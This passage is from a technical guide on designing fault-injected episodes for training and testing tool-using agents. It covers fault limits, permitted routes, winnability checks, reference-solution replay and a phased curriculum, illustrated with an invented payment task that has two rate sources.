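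A reviewer can first give the solver the fault schedule. A win proves that the episode is winnable, though only in the weaker sense. If the solver still fails, the reviewer can remove one fault at a time. Suppose the solver starts winning once C fails four times instead of five. The reviewer then only has to work out whether the fifth failure used up the calls or the solver wasted some. In training, unproven episodes should stay out of the main set until someone has won them.

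### The procedure in order

1. State the limits. For the invented task with two rate sources, these could be 12 calls, at most one of A and B down for good, no permanent fault in C, and at most four failed payments. One rate may be silently wrong, but only if both sources respond and reporting the conflict earns credit.
2. List the permitted routes and the conditions that each sensitive action must meet. If an agent later succeeds by a route that isn't on the list, either the list is missing a route or the rules are missing a condition.
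3. Check for breaking sets. Under every fault schedule within the limits, at least one route must remain, and the agent must have enough calls to find it and finish. If a schedule fails this check, tighten the limits or add an alternative tool.
4. Replay a reference solution under the same faults the agent faced. It should see only what the agent sees and should work under every schedule that looks the same at the start. For this task, a short script is enough: get a rate from both sources, use the remaining one if the other is down, report a conflict if they disagree, and otherwise pay, checking after each failed payment before trying again.
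5. Set aside the episodes without a successful run, report how many there are, and review them.
6. Widen the limits gradually, and repeat steps 2 to 5 after each change. Chen and colleagues did the widening in five phases. They began with at most two random faults per episode and no blocked routes. They then raised the share of episodes that required a switch to another tool to 20% and later 40%, and the cap on random faults to five. Episodes with no route left appeared only in the last two phases, at 10% and then 25%. The agent moved to the next phase only after passing set thresholds, such as switching tools often enough. In the payment task, the next change could be to add D and let C go down for good.
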